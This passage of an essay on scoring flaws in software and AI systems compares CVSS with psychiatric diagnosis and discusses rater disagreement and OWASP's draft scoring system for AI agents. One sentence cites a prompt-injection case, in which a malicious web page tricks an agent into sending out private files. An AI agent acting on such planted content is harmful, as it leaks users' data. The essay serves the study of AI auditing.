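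An experiment can settle some of these conflicts. The national database and two Linux companies recorded that an attacker needed no special privileges to exploit one flaw in software that isolates programs from one another. Two analysts who had carried out the attack said it required administrator rights inside the isolated program. Auditors can also run experiments on a model, whereas two psychiatrists who disagree about a patient usually can't settle the question that way.

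The CVSS record gives less support to the fear that companies will play down their own faults. Zhang and colleagues report that vendors who disagree with the database tend to give scores about 1.2 points higher. That figure comes from a regression comparing vendors with other kinds of organisation, so the evidence that vendors score higher than other reporters is stronger than the evidence that they score higher than the database. Vendors may score higher because they know more about the damage a flaw could do, or because they want customers to install the repair. They may also keep some flaws secret, and those never receive a score.

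Agreement appears to have improved. Before 2025, 48 per cent of reporting organisations typically differed from the database on at least one of the eight questions, and the figure has since fallen to 16 per cent. Longer descriptions may be part of the reason. But a flaw counts as agreed if only the reporting organisation scored it, so the figure could have fallen partly because the database's staff scored fewer flaws.

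CVSS is a better comparison than the DSM for weaknesses in AI systems that an attacker can exploit, such as when a malicious web page can trick an agent into sending out private files. Almost everyone agrees that such a weakness is bad, the developer can repair it, and a tester can check the repair. CVSS is a poor guide to "ideological neutrality" or "misalignment with human values", because people disagree about which behaviour counts as a fault. The psychiatric disputes remain the closer comparison for those entries.

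The assumption that severity is a property of the software itself is also harder to defend for AI. The same model may be harmless when it drafts emails but dangerous when it can move money. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a version of CVSS for AI agents and intends its scores to inform decisions to limit an agent or stop using it. According to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, the March 2026 draft adds factors such as the agent's independence and the tools it can use. These factors matter, but they also give raters more to disagree about. Before a regulator relies on the scores, someone should repeat Wunder and colleagues' study with them by asking a few hundred people to score the same agents twice, nine months apart.
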